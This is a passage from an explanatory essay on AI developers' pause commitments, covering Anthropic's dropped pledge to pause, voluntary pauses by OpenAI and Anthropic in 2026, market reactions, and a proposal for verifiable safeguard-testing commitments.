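How much ground a developer loses to competitors depends on what it does. Extra safeguards need not delay a release, and many tests take only days or weeks. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between US and Chinese models is generally 6 to 12 months. A two-week test would use up a fairly small part of such a lead, though an open-ended pause could use up all of it.

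### Pledges to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic now says it will implement safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

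Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. A more general argument against binding commitments is that the field changes so fast that a company might have to spend time meeting an outdated commitment when other work would do more for safety.

These are fair arguments against a long pause by one company, but they are less convincing as a reason to give up any firm commitment to a short one. A promise is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, and an exception for companies without a lead applies in exactly those conditions. Even the older promise was only as reliable as the tests behind it, because a developer has to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold before it can stop.

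Developers have still paused voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also pushed back the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models.

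Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. This was unusual, because the decisions in the table above that slowed or restricted a release all followed worrying or inconclusive results. It is also evidence that a company can act before a test result requires it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

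Amodei calls the delays costly. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, only 11 days after the company joined the stock market. One day's share price is weak evidence about the long-term cost, and other news may have affected it, but the rise does count against the assumption that investors will always penalise a delay.

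Outsiders cannot easily rely on a voluntary pause because the company chooses when it starts and ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also wants companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

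Getting rivals to agree to this would be difficult. Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In response, the Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that the obstacle was getting competitors, and especially rival states, to commit to an institution that might make them lose their advantages, rather than a lack of ideas about verification.

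A promise about testing would be easier to keep and to check than a promise about the overall pace of development. A developer could commit to keeping its stronger safeguards on each new model until named outside testers had tested that version in a published list of domains. It could still release the model in the meantime, so it could make this promise without waiting for its rivals. Anyone could compare the testers' reports with the list to see whether the developer had removed a safeguard too early.
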